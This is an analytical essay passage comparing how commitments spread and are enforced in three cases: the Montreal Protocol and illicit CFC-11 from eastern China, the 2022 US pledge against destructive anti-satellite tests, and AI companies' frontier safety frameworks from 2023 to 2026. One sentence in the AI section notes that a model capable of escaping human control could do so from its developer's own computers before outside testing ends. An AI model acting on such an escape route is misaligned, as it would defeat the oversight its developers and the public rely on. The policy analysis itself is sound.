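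Russia was the first serious test of this procedure. The country could not meet the 1996 deadline and was the only producer in its region, supplying at least 20 other countries. *Russia's Non-Compliance Tests the Ozone Regime* (1996) describes how the members decided the case over Russia's objections. They offered help, but with conditions on its reporting and exports. Foreign donors later paid Russian factories to close, and CFC production there ended in 2000. Victor (2000) argues that the protocol's own rewards and penalties are so small that they work only for minor violations, and that larger violations required stronger sanctions from outside the protocol. The donors' ability to withhold money was one such outside pressure.

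### When joining becomes the best choice

Barrett (2000), in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, explains why the trade restrictions mattered so much. Protecting the ozone layer resembles a prisoner's dilemma, but if members refuse to trade with outsiders, joining becomes a coordination problem in which every country prefers to join if enough others already have.

Suppose ten identical countries make CFCs. Giving them up costs a country 6 and brings a benefit of 1 to each of the ten, including itself. A country that gives them up is therefore 5 worse off than if it had not, whatever the others do, but if all ten gave them up, each would gain 4. Now suppose that trade in the affected goods between any two countries is worth 2 to each of them, and that treaty members trade these goods only with each other. The table shows one country's gain or loss compared with a world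 in which no country gives up CFCs and all of them trade.

| Other countries that have joined | If it joins | If it stays out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −23 | 0 |
| 3 | −14 | −3 |
| 5 | −8 | −5 |
| 6 | −5 | −6 |
| 9 | 4 | −9 |

A country does better outside the treaty until six others have joined. After that, it does better inside, and each new member leaves the outsiders worse off. Once seven have joined, the other three follow. This resembles the tipping that Kunreuther and Heal described among airlines, but the treaty's members create the pressure to join on purpose.

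The example also shows why the treaty needed its threshold. A country that joined alone and cut off trade with the nine others would lose 23. If the rules take effect only after seven ratifications, the first six countries lose nothing while they wait, and the seventh can ratify because it expects the last three to follow. Once all ten have joined, each gains 4.

A threat to cut off trade works only if others believe it, and carrying it out hurts both sides. In the example, each of the nine members loses 2 by excluding a single outsider. The threat was believable for CFCs because the trade affected was a small share of all commerce, and companies that had invested in substitutes were glad to have cheap CFC products kept out.

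Countries may also never need to carry out a believable threat. Barrett gives the example of the tariffs the United States put on steel in 2002. The World Trade Organization ruled against them, and the European Union prepared to retaliate against politically sensitive goods, including Florida citrus. President George W. Bush lifted the tariffs shortly before the retaliation would have begun.

### How much the trade penalties explain

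The protocol's negotiators disagreed about the purpose of the trade rules. Some told Brack that the main aim was to bring in as many countries as possible. Others regarded the main aim as stopping factories from moving to countries without limits, with wider membership as a side effect. Barrett points out that a restriction meant to offset this displacement has to match the harm done in making each product, while one meant to force countries to join can be crude.

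A more serious objection is that the United States, the most important country, needed no persuading. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), reports American government estimates from the time that the protocol's cuts would cost the United States $21 billion. The benefits, mostly fewer deaths from skin cancer, would be about $1.4 trillion if the United States acted alone and $3.6 trillion if everyone took part. These long-range figures are very uncertain, but the gap is so large that even a much smaller benefit would have justified acting alone. The United States was therefore not in a prisoner's dilemma, and the trade penalties cannot explain why it joined.

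They are more relevant to countries that expected to gain less. Ozone loss is slight over the tropics, and a poor country might reasonably have cared more about cheap refrigerators. India at first resisted the treaty and planned to expand its use of CFCs. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* attributes India's change of course in 1992 to its shrinking export market and the promise of payments. The two came at almost the same time, so nobody can say with confidence which was decisive.

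Barrett thinks the payments served a different purpose from the penalties. On this view, the payments gave poor countries a reason to join the treaty, but rich countries still needed a reason to keep paying, so the agreement still needed something to enforce it.

Falling costs also helped. Substitutes were cheaper and easier to develop than industry had predicted, and in many uses companies saved money by switching. In the example's terms, the cost of giving up CFCs fell from 6 towards 1, the point at which a country would act for its own benefit alone. The trade rules probably hastened this drop by giving companies a large, certain market for substitutes, but the drop also makes it impossible to measure how much the penalties contributed separately. Every country eventually joined, which at least fits Barrett's account.

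### CFC-11 from eastern China

Trade penalties on countries outside the treaty do not stop a member from breaking its rules. By 2010 the ban on making CFCs for ordinary uses covered every country, and reported production of CFC-11 was close to zero. In May 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and his colleagues reported in *Nature* that CFC-11 emissions had nonetheless risen.

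Researchers calculated the emissions from measurements of the air. Some CFC-11 still escapes legally from old foam and refrigerators, and sunlight in the upper atmosphere destroys a known fraction of the total each year. Emissions equal the amount destroyed minus the measured fall in the total. In round numbers, if the atmosphere contains 5 million tonnes and sunlight destroys 2 percent a year, the loss is 100,000 tonnes. If the total falls by only 40,000 tonnes, emissions must have been 60,000 tonnes.

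Measurements from remote stations showed that CFC-11 declined about half as fast after 2012 as before. Montzka and colleagues calculated that emissions had grown by about 13,000 tonnes a year (plus or minus 5,000), or 25 percent. Changes in winds could have distorted the estimate, but the difference in CFC-11 concentrations between the northern and southern hemispheres had also widened, which suggested a new source in the north. Air samples from Hawaii pointed to eastern Asia. The most likely cause was unreported new production.

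A year later, also in *Nature*, Matthew Rigby and colleagues traced much of the rise in emissions to eastern China. They used measurements from stations on the South Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma, close enough to the mainland to catch plumes of polluted air. When CFC-11 rose sharply at a station, they used weather models to work out where the air had come from. By combining many such episodes, they estimated that eastern China released about 7,000 tonnes more CFC-11 a year (give or take 3,000) in 2014 to 2017 than in 2008 to 2012. This increase, mostly from around Shandong and Hebei provinces, accounted for at least 40 to 60 percent of the global rise.

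Meanwhile the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had approached Chinese foam manufacturers, many of whom admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheaper and worked well. The Chinese government inspected factories, prosecuted some offenders and tightened its controls. It said it had found only small amounts of illegal production, much less than the atmospheric measurements implied. The protocol's members asked for more information but imposed no formal penalty.

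Emissions nevertheless fell. In 2021 Montzka and colleagues reported that the world released about 52,000 tonnes of CFC-11 in 2019, about 18,000 fewer than in 2018 and about the same as in 2008 to 2012. A companion study found that emissions from eastern China had returned to their earlier level.

The harm was limited because ozone loss depends on the combined emissions of all producers. The extra 13,000 tonnes a year was less than 2 percent of peak annual world production, so the cheating delayed the recovery only slightly. NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022) reports that the total amount of ozone-depleting substances in the air kept falling.

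Exposure apparently worked, and nobody needed permission to enter a Chinese factory to get the evidence. The Biological Weapons Convention has never had that advantage. But the offenders seem to have been private firms whose government was willing to act once the evidence was public. A government running the production itself might have denied it, as the Soviet Union did over Sverdlovsk.

Luck also played a part in the detection, because two stations happened to be downwind of Shandong. Even then, more than five years passed between the rise in emissions and a published report of it. No station was close enough to large parts of South America, Africa, the Middle East and South Asia to detect a similar source there, and the studies could not determine where the rest of the increase came from.

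### Recovery and monitoring in 2026

According to the Ozone Secretariat, countries have phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances. The World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that levels of these substances over Antarctica have fallen by about a third since peaking around 2000, relative to their level before the ozone hole appeared. It cites the 2022 scientific assessment, which expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, if countries keep to current policies. A new assessment may revise those dates. NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) lists the full report for release at the end of 2026.

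The size of the ozone hole in any one year is a poor measure of progress because weather also affects it. The 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth smallest since 1992, but NOAA (2026) reports that the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. An unusually strong polar vortex, the ring of winds that traps cold air over Antarctica and creates the conditions for ozone loss, caused the increase. A NASA researcher estimated that the same weather would have produced a hole one to two million square miles larger if the chemicals had still been at their 2000 peak.

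The treaty also has a gap. It exempts ozone-depleting substances that factories use up as feedstock, the raw material for other chemicals, because negotiators assumed that very little would leak. Reimann et al. (2026) estimate that leakage is typically 3.6 percent of production, not the 0.5 percent assumed in earlier projections, and find that feedstock use is growing. If nothing changes, this could delay the ozone layer's recovery over the middle latitudes by about seven years, even if every country complies with the treaty.

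Monitoring is getting weaker in some respects. The International Ozone Commission warned in *World Ozone Day* (2025) that the satellites, balloons and ground stations that track the ozone layer could all lose funding. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reported the World Meteorological Organization's finding that the network of ground stations was already shrinking. These stations mostly measure ozone. Catching the next illegal producer depends more on measuring the banned gases near industrial regions, and few stations do that.

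Measurements already show another discrepancy: emissions of HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas, are higher than countries' reports can account for. The protocol has covered HFC-23 since its members extended it to such gases in 2016. In November 2026 the members encouraged one another to share their measurements voluntarily and asked their scientists for further analysis. They also discussed building new stations in poorly covered regions, particularly in the global South, but could not agree on the arrangements for host countries, and the meeting ended without a decision.

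## The American pledge of 2022 not to test destructive anti-satellite missiles

In November 2021 Russia destroyed one of its own satellites with a direct-ascent anti-satellite missile, which flies up from the Earth to its target. The US military counted more than 1,500 fragments the same day, whereas researchers took years to trace illegal CFC-11 to eastern China. The United States, China and India had done the same as Russia in earlier years. In April 2022 the United States promised to carry out no more such tests. The pledge was unilateral and unconditional, like the US renunciation of biological weapons in 1969.

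### Why one test endangers everyone

Fragments in low orbit travel at several kilometres a second, so even a piece one centimetre across can wreck a satellite. They soon spread around the Earth and cross the paths of spacecraft from every country, and nobody has a practical way to collect them. How long they stay in orbit depends mainly on their height. Thin air slows low fragments and brings them down within a few years, but high ones can stay up for decades.

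In January 2007 China destroyed an old weather satellite at an altitude of 865 kilometres. The Secure World Foundation's *Chinese Direct Ascent Anti-Satellite Testing* (2024), a fact sheet from a research group on space security, reports that the test created 3,536 pieces of debris larger than 10 centimetres, which will probably stay in orbit for decades. Russia's target in 2021 was lower, at a little under 500 kilometres. According to SpacePolicyOnline's *Three More Countries Join Pledge Against Destructive ASAT Tests*, only 300 of the 1,790 tracked pieces from the Russian test were still in orbit by February 2023. Even this short-lived debris was dangerous. The seven people aboard the International Space Station, two of them Russian, sheltered in their capsules, and NASA estimated that the test had doubled the station's risk from debris. Russia's foreign ministry said there was no threat.

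The Secure World Foundation's *2026 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report* counts 6,904 catalogued pieces of debris from all the four countries' tests, of which 2,773 are still in orbit. China's 2007 test produced about half of the total, and about twenty times as many pieces as an American missile strike on a satellite in 2008. A single test at high altitude can do more lasting damage than several at low altitude.

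### What the United States promised

According to the White House's *Vice President Harris Advances National Security Norms in Space* (2022), the United States promised "not to conduct destructive, direct-ascent anti-satellite (ASAT) missile testing". The promise is narrow. It still allows the United States to fire such a missile at an empty point in space, as Russia did several times before 2021, and to attack satellites from other satellites or with jamming, lasers and cyberattacks. It also allows the United States to build and deploy the missiles, and to use them in a war.

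Even a missile that destroys a satellite in peacetime might not count as a test under the pledge. The American government said that it shot down its own failed satellite in 2008 to keep toxic fuel from reaching the ground, though others suspected that it was responding to China's test the year before. A Chinese expert interviewed for *Direct-Ascent Anti-Satellite Missile Tests* (Sooi, 2023) pointed out that the United States could use the same justification again. An official from an allied country, also interviewed, said that the Americans had chosen the pledge's wording partly to keep their freedom to operate in space.

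The pledge is also not law, so any president can drop it. Congress did pass a law in 1985 that barred tests against objects in space for as long as Moscow also held off, but President Ronald Reagan threatened to veto its renewal a year later. The Lowy Institute's *Golden Dome*, an Australian commentary from October 2026, found no bill since 2022 that would make the current pledge binding.

The United States gave up very little by making the pledge. It had destroyed satellites with missiles in 1985 and 2008, and the Secure World Foundation said the pledge made firm what had been implicit policy ever since. The Carnegie Endowment (2022) noted that the country had not stated any intention since the Cold War to field a missile made specifically for destroying satellites. It hardly needs one, because the missile that hit the satellite in 2008 was a repurposed missile-defence interceptor, and the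 United States still has many of these.

Satellites are also easier to hit than incoming missiles, because they follow predictable paths and seldom carry decoys. The Federation of American Scientists' 2026 essay *Debris-Creating Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits* argues that a country can therefore prove that it can hit them through ordinary missile-defence tests and simulations. It adds that the United States probably would not have made the pledge if it had doubted that it could disrupt an enemy's satellites in wartime.

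The United States also had more to lose from debris than any other country. Audrey Schaffer, then director for space policy at the National Security Council, said that no country depended more on space, and the Defense Department was among the pledge's earliest supporters. All this suggests that the pledge had little direct value, because the United States was already unlikely to run another destructive test. Most of its value had to come from its effect on other countries.

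### Who followed

Nine countries made the same promise before the end of 2022, and 36 had done so by October 2023.

| When | New pledges | Total |
|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | United States | 1 |
| May 2022 | Canada | 2 |
| July 2022 | New Zealand | 3 |
| September 2022 | Germany, Japan | 5 |
| October 2022 | South Korea, United Kingdom | 7 |
| By early December 2022 | Australia, France, Switzerland | 10 |
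| Early 2023 | Austria, Italy, Netherlands | 13 |
| June 2023 | The other 22 members of the European Union | 35 |
| October 2023 | Costa Rica, Norway | 37 |

The American example clearly prompted some of these pledges. Japan said it had decided after considering the American announcement, and South Korea's representative mentioned the announcement when making the country's own promise. New pledges later slowed, and in October 2026 the Lowy Institute still put the number of countries that had made one at about three dozen.

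The United States also took the idea to the United Nations. On 7 December 2022 the General Assembly voted 155 to 9, with 9 abstentions, to adopt a resolution calling on all states to make the pledge (UN General Assembly, *Destructive direct-ascent anti-satellite missile testing*, 2022). Russia and China voted against it, along with Belarus, Bolivia, the Central African Republic, Cuba, Iran, Nicaragua and Syria. India abstained.

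Voting for the resolution did not commit a state to the pledge, and fewer than a quarter of the states that supported it had made the pledge by October 2023. Brazil encouraged others to make it but did not do so itself. A South African representative, speaking personally, told Sooi that many developing countries lack the technical and legal experts to work out what they would be giving up. There was also some resentment that rich countries had acquired a capability and were now asking others to do without it.

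Russia and China made a similar complaint at the United Nations. Russian diplomats said that the pledge would leave some states with a sword and others without a shield. That complaint fits a country that has never tested such a missile, but Russia and China both had. They also objected that the pledge was too narrow. They want a treaty against all weapons in space and have drafted one, while the United States considers bans on particular technologies unworkable. The Lowy Institute's commentary suggests that each side offers binding rules only where it would lose little.

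Russia and China nevertheless joined five other states in calling the pledge "a step in the right direction", and several of the people Sooi interviewed thought that rivalry with the United States explained their votes better than the text did. Both countries also had military reasons. A Russian expert said that Ukraine's use of satellites in the war made it illogical for Moscow to support a ban, but doubted that Russia wanted to use the missiles there. The Chinese expert said that China's vote did not mean it was planning a test, but that China preferred to keep the option of destroying a satellite as a warning if it came under severe threat.

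India said it wanted a binding treaty covering every threat in space, and that debris was a matter for a different UN committee. It seemed the most open of the three to changing its mind, because it did not rule out voluntary measures.

### Promises by countries that have no such missiles

Of the 37 countries that have made the pledge, only the United States has ever destroyed a satellite with a missile. The Secure World Foundation lists 13 countries that are developing some means of attacking satellites, even if only jamming, and seven of them have made the pledge: Australia, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Of the countries that followed the United States, Japan probably gave up the most, because its warships carry the same family of interceptor that the United States used to destroy a satellite in 2008.

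The pledge from most of the others has no direct value at present, since a country like Costa Rica was never going to run such a test. It is also poor evidence of how a country would behave if it acquired an anti-satellite missile, because a country without one gives up nothing by promising, just as the Texas students gave up nothing by choosing high numbers when effort was free.

Such pledges may still matter later. The Chinese expert thought that India had carried out its 2019 test to show other space powers that it was one of them. A government tempted to do the same in the 2030s might have to break its own pledge, and if enough countries have condemned such tests, the test may bring it more embarrassment than prestige. Schaffer similarly argued that a real norm needed a "critical mass" of countries to make the commitment. A representative of the Philippines argued instead that the countries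 with the missiles should be the ones to promise. The record so far supports the Philippine view, because Russia, China and India carried out every destructive test that the United States did not, and none of them has made the pledge.

### Why a violation would be obvious

When the United States announced the pledge, the State Department called it "verifiable and attributable by many parties". A missile launch is hard to miss, and destroying a satellite leaves hundreds of pieces that radars can detect. Several governments and private companies track this debris independently, so no country has to rely on another's account. The Federation of American Scientists' essay describes the attribution of such tests as undisputed.

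Iran complained that the resolution contained no verification mechanism, but this pledge needs one less than most. A cloud of debris is a violation whatever the missile's owner intended, unless the owner denies that the strike was a test, whereas inspectors of a biological laboratory would have to judge what its cultures were for. The Russian expert asked where the line would run between an anti-satellite test and a missile-defence test. Observers can usually tell the two apart by the debris, because a missile-defence interceptor normally hits something that was already about to fall back to Earth.

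Tracking can show that a country has kept its promise so far, but not whether it would keep it in a crisis.

### Five years without a test

Up to early December 2026, no country had carried out a destructive direct-ascent test since Russia's in November 2021. Supporters of the pledge can point to this record, but such tests were already rare. Russia, China and India carried out three between them in the fifteen years from 2007 to 2021, or one every five years on average. If they had continued at random at the same rate, the chance of seeing none between the American pledge and December 2026 would be

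e^(−0.2 × 4.6) ≈ 0.40

A gap this long between tests would therefore be quite likely even if the pledge had changed nothing. The gap would have to last about fifteen years for that chance to fall to 5 percent.

China's restraint also seems to have causes other than the American pledge. China has kept testing interceptors but has not destroyed a satellite since 2007, fifteen years before the pledge. The Chinese expert said that countries that have already shown they can hit a satellite have no technical reason to do it again, and that international pressure and legal liability were holding them back before the pledge.

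China and Russia also have spacecraft to protect. The U.S. Space Force's *Space Threat Fact Sheet* describes how debris damaged the window of a Chinese crew spacecraft, forcing China to quickly launch an uncrewed replacement. The Secure World Foundation found that countries at war were using only non-destructive means against satellites, such as jamming, which can disable an enemy's satellite without endangering their own.

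The pledge may still have had some effect. It may have made testing more politically damaging, and a government that quietly decided against a test would be unlikely to announce it. But several other explanations would each be enough to account for the restraint of the three other states that have tested these missiles.

### The weapons it leaves out

In late October 2026, China fired a projectile from a satellite, apparently at a missile launched from Earth. The Straits Times could not establish whether it hit (*China fired satellite weapon at missile in unprecedented space test, sources say*, 2026). Because the weapon was fired from orbit, the American pledge would not have covered the test even if China had made the same promise. The test was also much harder for outsiders to detect and interpret. The public first heard of it in December, and the American commander in the Pacific, Admiral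 Sam Paparo, said China had used the ground launch to mask it.

In September 2026 the United States acknowledged for the first time that it had weapons in orbit. The Secure World Foundation thinks these are probably jammers or similar devices, because American policy is to avoid creating debris. *New Details On China’s Orbital Missile Interceptor Test* (Altman, 2026) reports Air Force Secretary Troy Meink as saying that the United States and its allies had long limited their own space weapons in the hope that others would do the same, but that China's continued testing had made such restraint irresponsible. Meink had a programme to justify, but if his account is right, American restraint much broader than the 2022 pledge failed to persuade China to follow.

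The United States has not withdrawn the 2022 pledge but seems less interested in promoting it. In July 2026 its delegate gave a UN working group seven proposals for responsible behaviour in space, and the pledge was not among them. Other delegates at the talks still wanted a ban on destructive tests, and some wanted it to be legally binding.

The Federation of American Scientists' essay proposes extending the pledge to every test that creates debris, including tests of weapons in orbit. This would close the largest gap in the original wording and keep the pledge easy to verify. It would also constrain the United States more than the original did, because President Donald Trump's Golden Dome missile-defence programme calls for hundreds or thousands of interceptors in orbit, and the Space Force hopes to run a first test in 2028.

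## How AI companies' safety frameworks spread from 2023 to 2026

The AI developer Anthropic published a safety policy in September 2023. OpenAI had a similar policy within three months and Google DeepMind within eight, and twelve companies had one by the end of 2025. The companies that followed Anthropic included those best able to build the same dangerous systems. By contrast, most of the countries that copied the American promise on missile tests had no such missiles.

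A frontier safety framework is a company's published rule that a model reaching a stated dangerous ability must have stated safeguards. Anthropic calls its version the Responsible Scaling Policy. One threshold in the 2025 text was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model that reached this threshold needed a stricter set of safeguards against misuse and theft, called ASL-3. Theft matters because a trained model is a file of numbers, called its weights, and anyone who copies the file has the model.

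The original policy was a unilateral and unconditional pledge, because its requirements depended on what the company's own model could do, whatever rivals were doing. It also cost the company fairly little at first, because it required the expensive safeguards only when a model neared or crossed a threshold, and Anthropic did not apply ASL-3 to any model until May 2025.

Later frameworks vary in how much of this design they keep. METR, a research group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve frameworks. All twelve describe safeguards for released models, and eleven cover the security of weights. Only nine set capability thresholds, and eight state conditions for halting development. The frameworks of Cohere, Naver and NVIDIA lack the thresholds that act as the central trigger in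 Anthropic's policy.

### From one company to twelve

In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect the weights and report publicly on what the models could do. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Under these commitments, companies did not have to state in advance which abilities would be too dangerous to release without stronger safeguards.

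Anthropic's safety framework took effect on 19 September 2023. Five weeks later, the British government was preparing to host the first international AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park, and had asked leading developers to set out their safety policies in nine areas. *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (UK Government, 2023) lists "responsible capability scaling" as the first of these areas. The seven companies that had been the first to make safety commitments at the White House published their answers.

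OpenAI's Preparedness Framework followed in December 2023 and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Later that May, at a second summit, held in Seoul, 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The law firm Freshfields summarised the terms in *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*. Each company agreed to publish a framework stating the level at which a risk became "intolerable", and not to develop or release a model if safeguards could not keep the risk below that level. The details were due before the next summit, in France in early 2025. MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, Magic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.AI, signed just before that summit opened, bringing the total to 20.

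Twelve of the 20 signatories had published a framework by December 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) names six that had not: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi and Zhipu, which now trades as Z.ai. None of the Chinese signatories, which made the promise at Seoul or soon after, had published one.

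### Whether the first pledge caused the others

Anthropic had hoped its policy would start a "race to the top", in which companies compete to improve their safeguards. Anthropic (2026) writes that the policy did encourage others, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. The order of events is consistent with this, but Anthropic has an interest in the claim, and both companies were under several other pressures at the time.

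The British request is the most serious rival explanation, because the government asked OpenAI and Google DeepMind for this kind of policy before either had published a full one. But it cannot be the whole explanation. Amazon, Inflection, Meta and Microsoft answered the same request in October 2023, yet an earlier edition of the comparison, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), found that only three companies had released detailed policies before the Seoul summit. The request was also probably not independent of Anthropic's example. Its term "responsible capability scaling" closely resembles the title of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published five weeks earlier, though both phrases may owe something to METR.

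The White House commitments have the same weakness as an explanation, since they also covered all seven companies. But they had gotten the companies used to promising tests for biological and cyber dangers, so adopting a framework was a smaller step than it would have been a year earlier.

Shared staff could explain why it was these three companies and not the others. Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI only a few years earlier, and METR's founder, Beth Barnes, had worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind. People who had discussed the same dangers for years might have written similar policies even if nobody had gone first. But Anthropic's example would also have mattered most to its closest rivals, who compete with it for the same researchers, so the pattern fits both explanations equally well. At most, the public record shows that Anthropic's policy probably affected when its two rivals acted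 and what they wrote. It doesn't show whether they would have acted at all without it.

The later adopters are easier to explain, because Amazon, Meta and Microsoft all published frameworks in February 2025, when the Seoul deadline fell. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published a draft the same month. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft had been able to read Anthropic's policy for almost 17 months by then. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) counts at least twelve companies with published or announced frameworks, and dates more than half of the frameworks to 2025. Every company on METR's list had signed the Seoul commitments. Companies willing to sign are presumably also more willing to publish, which explains some of that overlap, but Anthropic's 2023 example does not explain why so many companies acted in the same month of 2025.

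If Anthropic influenced this second group, it did so mainly through governments. The Seoul terms called for thresholds, safeguards and a promise to stop if the safeguards failed, all of which were already in the first three frameworks. Officials could reasonably demand such a document once three leading companies had written one. Stelling and colleagues argue more generally that when one company commits to a measure, others find it harder to claim that the measure is impractical.

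### How companies kept their promises to the White House

A company can publish a framework without changing its conduct, so counting frameworks gives only an upper limit on how much conduct changed. The most systematic check on conduct is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no items, such as whether a company has outsiders attack its models to find flaws. The researchers then looked for public evidence, up to the end of 2024, that each of the 16 signatories had met each item. Two of them separately scored all 480 combinations of company and item, agreed on about three-quarters, and settled the rest with their co-authors.

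| Company | Share of the 30 items met |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Microsoft | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | 67% |
| IBM | 53% |
| Adobe, Nvidia, Salesforce | 50% |
| Cohere | 43% |
| Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 37% |
| Apple | 13% |

The average was 53 percent. (The paper's text prints 37 percent for Adobe, but its averages come out right only if Adobe scored 50.)

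Companies scored lowest on securing model weights, averaging 17 percent, with 11 of the 16 scoring zero. Only Anthropic described a programme for catching insiders who might steal or leak a model. The next lowest score, 34 percent, was for rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had tested for every kind of risk listed in the commitments, and only they had agreements allowing a government institute to examine their models. No company met the item on helping citizens understand the technology.

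Companies scored highest on commitments that required little of them or helped sales. All 16 reported what their models could do, which also advertises the models. The score for marking AI-made sound and images was 92 percent, but that includes automatic full marks for companies that make neither. The eight that do make them scored 84 percent.

Some of the low scores are harsher than the companies' conduct deserves. Wang and colleagues counted only what companies had disclosed, so a company that had excellent security but sensibly kept it secret would score zero. They also point out that some signatories barely develop models and have few weights to protect. Of the eight commitments, only the one on public reporting required companies to publish evidence that they had complied, and nobody had the job of checking.

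The scores also don't show whether the commitments changed what the companies did. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 percent, while the eight that signed two months later averaged 45 percent. Since both groups had more than 15 months to comply, Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's existing practices fit the commitments better. If so, the best performers mostly pledged precautions they would have taken anyway, and their pledges had little direct value.

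### What the frameworks commit companies to

Stelling and colleagues, most of whom work at the research group SaferAI, graded the text of the frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 percent. Low scores are unsurprising, since those industries have had decades of practice, but a company that adopted the best existing provision on every criterion would have scored 54 percent. Competitors have therefore already promised much of what the frameworks lack.

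The gaps are mostly in the parts that would bind a company. Every framework scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk the company would accept. Most use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and they often leave unclear who makes the final decision. An outsider would struggle to show that a company had broken such a promise.

For a newer scorecard, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine developers on evidence up to June 2026. The table shows their grades for safety frameworks next to the earlier percentages.

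| Developer | Score from Stelling and colleagues | Grade from Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B− |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C |
| Meta | 21% | C− |
| xAI | 16% | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | no framework | D− |
| Z.ai | no framework | D− |
| DeepSeek | no framework | F |
| Mistral | no framework | F |

The two rankings nearly agree, although they measure different things and the institute's grades come from a panel that is not neutral. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. The reviewers objected that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do.

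### Late reports and changed conduct

Several companies have missed their own deadlines or left out promised steps. In February 2025 The Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies, reported that most of the original Seoul signatories, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not fully kept their promise. Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 but did not publish its model card, which reports the model's safety tests, until about three weeks later. Google described the March release as experimental.

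xAI's record is worse. Its draft framework set specific thresholds for dangerous abilities. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4, a model that exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests, and did so without a model card, although it had promised to share test results. The final framework, published in August, no longer contained those thresholds. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers later found no procedure at xAI that connects crossing a threshold with a decision about release, so that the remaining thresholds do not bind the company in practice.

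Anthropic's known lapses are much smaller, and they are public because Anthropic reported them. In October 2024, it admitted finishing one round of tests three days late and omitting some basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities (Anthropic 2026, version history). It judged that neither lapse had made its models less safe, then lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six. The longer interval may well have been sensible, since rushed tests can be poor ones, but Anthropic was also relaxing a rule soon after breaking it, and nobody outside the company was in a position to object.

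A company can also keep its promise to test a model but take the risk before testing is finished. OpenAI disclosed that one model was used widely inside the company before outside experts finished testing it. Most frameworks focus on public release, yet a model capable of escaping human control could do so from the developer's own computers.

Some evidence suggests that frameworks improved companies' conduct. Anthropic writes that it built more accurate classifiers because it had to meet its own ASL-3 standard. These programs screen users' requests and the model's answers to block help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic adds that some other companies have since introduced similar filters. The company is describing its own success, but filters are a real precaution, and they cost money to run and sometimes block legitimate users. Rivals may have copied them because Anthropic had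 shown that they worked, which would be a more valuable effect on others than the eleven documents. They may also have built them because their own models had become dangerous enough to need them.

### From voluntary document to law

Governments have begun to require the safety frameworks that companies first adopted voluntarily. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. New York's RAISE Act has a similar requirement. In the European Union, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must by law manage severe risks, and can show that they do so by signing a code of practice. Signatories must give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office and define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached.

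Anthropic writes that the principles behind the voluntary frameworks, including its own, helped to inform all three. This is more plausible than its claim about rivals, because the laws require the same kind of document and legislators had examples to read. People in AI policy made a similar point about voluntary commitments in general, telling the newsletter Transformer that such commitments let policymakers see prototypes of possible rules in action (*AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*). The first pledge's most lasting effect may have been its influence on these laws, since they also bind companies that never wanted to follow anyone's example.

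However, the laws largely leave the content of the frameworks to the companies. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that it is still unclear what would count as a violation. A $1 million fine is also very little for a company that spends billions on computing. Under the voluntary system, a company that broke an ambitious promise risked only embarrassment. Now it can also be fined, which gives it a reason to make vaguer or more modest promises.

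Anthropic already keeps two documents, the Responsible Scaling Policy and a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which it published in December 2025 and uses to meet the new legal requirements. Stelling and colleagues assessed the older policy because they found it more comprehensive. The law thus requires considerably less than the most careful company had promised voluntarily, and Anthropic remains free to weaken its voluntary commitments, as it did when it rewrote the policy in February 2026.

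### Developers without a framework

Four of the nine developers in the 2026 index have no framework. DeepSeek and Alibaba never signed the Seoul commitments. Mistral and Z.ai signed them but did not publish a framework. Developers without a framework may still take some care. Alibaba, for example, has safety staff both in the team that builds its models and in its security department. Alibaba and Z.ai scored low, and the institute's reviewers credit Chinese regulation for much of what they did score.

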